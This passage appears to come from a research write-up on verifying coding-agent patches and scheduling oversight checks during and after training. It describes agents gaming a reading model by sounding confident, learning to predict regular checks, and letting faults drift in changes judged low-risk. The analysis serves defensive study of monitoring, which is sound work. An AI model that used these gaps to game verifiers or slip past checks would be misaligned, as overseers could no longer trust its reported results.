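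The reading model had a different weakness. It was given the agent's patch and the record of the agent's work, including remarks such as "Great! The fix works." Jain and colleagues found that it attended heavily to these remarks, even when the patch was wrong. When it was given only the patch, its success rate in choosing patches fell to 37.6%, so the record does contain useful information. But an agent trained against such a model could earn a higher score just by sounding more confident.

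The combined method first keeps only the patches that the reading model rates highest. It then removes those that do worse on the existing tests and calculates

score = number of new tests passed + reading score.

The reading score lies between 0 and 1, so at this stage it only breaks ties. A patch that passes 8 tests and has a reading score of 0.2 gets 8.2, which beats the 7.9 of a patch that passes 7 tests and has a reading score of 0.9. Because the reading model also determines the shortlist, it can exclude a correct patch before any test runs, just as an early stage in a cascade can.

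Adding more tests raised the success rate more than adding more patches, and usually took less computing. Going from 16 patches per task to 21 raised the rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 patches and running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. But as Shum and colleagues found with reward models, a good method for choosing among finished attempts can still work poorly as a reward.

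### What each schedule leaves open to drift

The best schedule depends on how long a fault stays visible. A slow start-up persists until somebody fixes it, so any later check of start-up time can find it. But if an agent deletes another team's file during a task, later checks of the product may miss the deletion, and someone would have to examine that task to find it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, the developer can run about five end-to-end checks, and a check always detects a fault if one is present.

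| Schedule | Average delay in finding a lasting fault | Chance of examining the change behind a one-off fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20th change | 9.5 changes | 5% |
| Only after the last change | 49.5 changes | 1% |
| The five riskiest changes | Depends on when they occur | High if the risk estimate is good, zero for changes it ranks low |
| Each change with a 5% chance | 19 changes | 5% |

Regular checks find lasting faults about twice as fast as random ones, because random checks sometimes leave long gaps. But an agent in training may learn to predict regular checks. A single check at the end leaves the developer four of the five checks for finding the cause. Checking the halfway version, then halving the remaining range each time, narrows 100 changes to six or seven. By the time of the final check, however, the agent may have built a great deal on top of the fault.

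Risk-based checks are the only ones in the table that can examine most one-off faults on this budget, but they keep missing faults wherever the risk estimate is wrong. For example, a rule based on the size of a change would usually skip a one-line edit to a configuration file, even though it can take down a whole service. Properties can drift for a long time in changes that look safe, and those changes will continue to seem safe because no faults are reported.

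Random audits can correct this, because every change has some chance of selection. A developer might use four checks on the riskiest changes and one on a change picked at random from the rest. The random check would rarely catch a particular fault, but over many projects the developer would learn how often changes judged safe contain faults. The developer could also use these results to estimate the defect rate for the decision rule, since the riskiest changes alone are an unrepresentative sample.

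A cascade has the same weakness as a risk-based schedule, because its early stages determine what reaches the costly check. Carlini's compiler project had a different weakness. Each agent ran a fixed sample of the tests, so it could keep breaking tests that only other agents ran. Giving each agent a new sample from time to time would fix this, but it would also make it harder to tell new faults from old ones.

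### Schedules during training

These studies measure how schedules affect models that have already been trained. *SWE-VERIFIER* trained the verifier but didn't change the coding agents' weights, and Lin and colleagues also applied their execution quotas to trained agents. EvoAlloc and Luo and colleagues' systems are somewhat closer to training, because the programs that survive a check shape later ones. But the language models writing those programs didn't change, so no learned habit could carry over to a new task.

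Some of these results could reverse if the checks were used in training. A check near the end of a run may be the most efficient way to improve a finished agent's patch, but a model trained with it may learn little about which earlier step caused a failure. Half of the questions may be enough to guide a search, but a model that trains on that half for weeks may neglect the rest. The Qwen Team ran a slow review at regular intervals during training but compared it only with having no monitor, so the experiment doesn't show whether another schedule would have worked better.

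A direct test would train four copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same hour-long check run the same number of times, and vary only which attempts are checked. The first copy could get the check on every attempt at a random tenth of tasks, the second on a random tenth of attempts, the third on the tenth that looked riskiest, and the fourth only during the last tenth of training. The random audits would need the larger reward described in section 2. The researchers would then remove the check and measure, on new tasks, a property that only this check had covered, such as start-up time. With 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, the checks would take 800 machine-hours per copy, or 3,200 in total.
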